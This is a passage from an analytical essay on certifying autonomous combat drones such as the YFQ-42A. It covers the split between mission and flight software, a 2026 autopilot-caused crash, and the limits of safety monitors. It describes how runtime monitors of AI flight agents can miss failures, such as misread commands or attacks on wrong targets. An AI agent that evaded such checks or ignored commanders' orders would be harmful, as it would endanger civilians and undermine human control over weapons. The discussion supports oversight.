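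An Air Force standard defines how the two parts connect, so a company can write mission software without building the aircraft. Colonel John Dayton called the approach "mission autonomy sold separately" (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). He said that replacing a human-machine interface had once taken four months and now took under five hours in the laboratory.

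The division also has an airworthiness purpose. A slide in the Department of the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) lists among the standard's benefits that it "minimizes airworthiness impacts to deploy new capability". This is close to the argument for certifying the safety system, which is that the flying part could be approved once and the tactical part then changed without repeating the work. The slide presents this benefit as an aim and includes no test results. The promise of "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical components in the same briefing applies to a related architecture, the Agile Mission Suite.

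The boundary between mission software and flight software may be less clear than the table suggests. Shield AI says its mission software lets an aircraft reroute around no-fly zones and avoid obstacles, and both affect safety. If the flight software does not enforce the same limits independently, the aircraft's safety depends on the mission software, and a certifying authority would have to examine that software. The aircraft makers are responsible for joining the two, according to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

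If the mission software failed, the flight software would be the natural replacement, since it could hold a safe path or bring the aircraft home. But on 6 April 2026, flight software caused a YFQ-42A to crash shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says a safety review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* confirms that the autopilot was part of the flight autonomy software, separate from the "AI pilot".

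The crash counts against two of the premises. The software that is supposed to be safe after a disconnection can itself destroy the aircraft, and the checks it passed before flight did not prevent that. An agent flying the same aircraft could have crashed even if it had behaved perfectly. On VISTA, a pilot might have noticed that the jet was responding wrongly and taken over.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the autopilot was new. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* calls it a newly designed, high-performance system, whereas VISTA's trips had been in use for more than two decades. Engineers also found the cause, corrected the software and satisfied the technical authorities within about six weeks. With a neural network, they might have struggled to isolate the fault or to show that the repair had changed nothing else. The crash of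 one prototype is therefore a reason to demand more evidence about the flight software, but it is only weak evidence that learned software would be as easy to approve.

The cause of the crash also shows how mission decisions can affect the flight software. An aircraft's centre of gravity affects how strongly its nose responds to the controls, and its weight determines how much lift it needs. Both change when the aircraft releases a missile. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A has fired an AIM-120 missile, which weighs more than 300 pounds, from its internal bay. The flight software has to remain reliable in every condition the mission software can put the aircraft in, including just after a launch.

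The standard for safety also changes when nobody is on board. Over an empty range, deliberately crashing the aircraft may be an acceptable last resort if it protects people. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programs, described the April loss as part of a program set up to learn, even by "failing forward". A crash would be unacceptable over a town or beside a piloted fighter. Before the aircraft could enter service, its makers would have to show that the flight software, or a filter with a reliable backup manoeuvre, can bring it to safety from any situation the agent has put it in. If the aircraft relies on a remote operator instead, they would also have to show what happens when the radio link fails.

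### Safe flying and useful fighting

A certifying authority could accept all four premises and still know almost nothing about whether the agent can perform its mission. An agent that flew straight and level for an hour would trigger no safety trips. Hobbs and colleagues recognise this distinction by listing mission failure as a separate loss, alongside injury and damage.

They also explain why it matters for safety. If a test fails, the pilots have to fly again and take the same risks a second time. In combat the connection is more direct, because an uncrewed wingman that stays out of danger may let the pilot it was supposed to protect be shot down. A safety system that intervenes too readily could have the same effect.

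Because the dogfight results are classified, the public has little evidence of how well ACE's agents perform. The Air Force presumably knows the scores, but to decide whether to use an agent in service, it would also need results against opponents who do not share their position or follow training rules.

Whether the software follows orders is also a separate question, because a monitor that checks only speed, height and distance would not stop an aircraft from attacking the wrong target. In February 2026, Collins's software controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent it commands. General Atomics reported that the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy", but the published account gives no error rate. Commanders would want to know how often the software misunderstood a command, and whether it stopped an attack when told to.

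That gap is serious when an aircraft carries weapons. The ACE flights used only simulated weapons, so an agent's mistaken shot could not hurt anyone. The YFQ-42A's missile was real, but it was aimed at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Such a test can show that the aircraft releases a missile safely, but not that its software can tell a hostile aircraft from an airliner.

A safety system can enforce some limits on weapon use. The War Zone reports that the protections on VISTA included code to restrict the use of weapons. Engineers could verify a rule that blocks every launch outside a set area or without a person's consent. But the law of war also requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the likely harm to bystanders. Whether a launch is lawful can therefore depend on what the target is, who is near it and what the commander knew, and a monitor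 has no simple way to measure any of these. The ACE dogfights did not test whether the agent could distinguish targets, because it faced a single opponent that was already identified.
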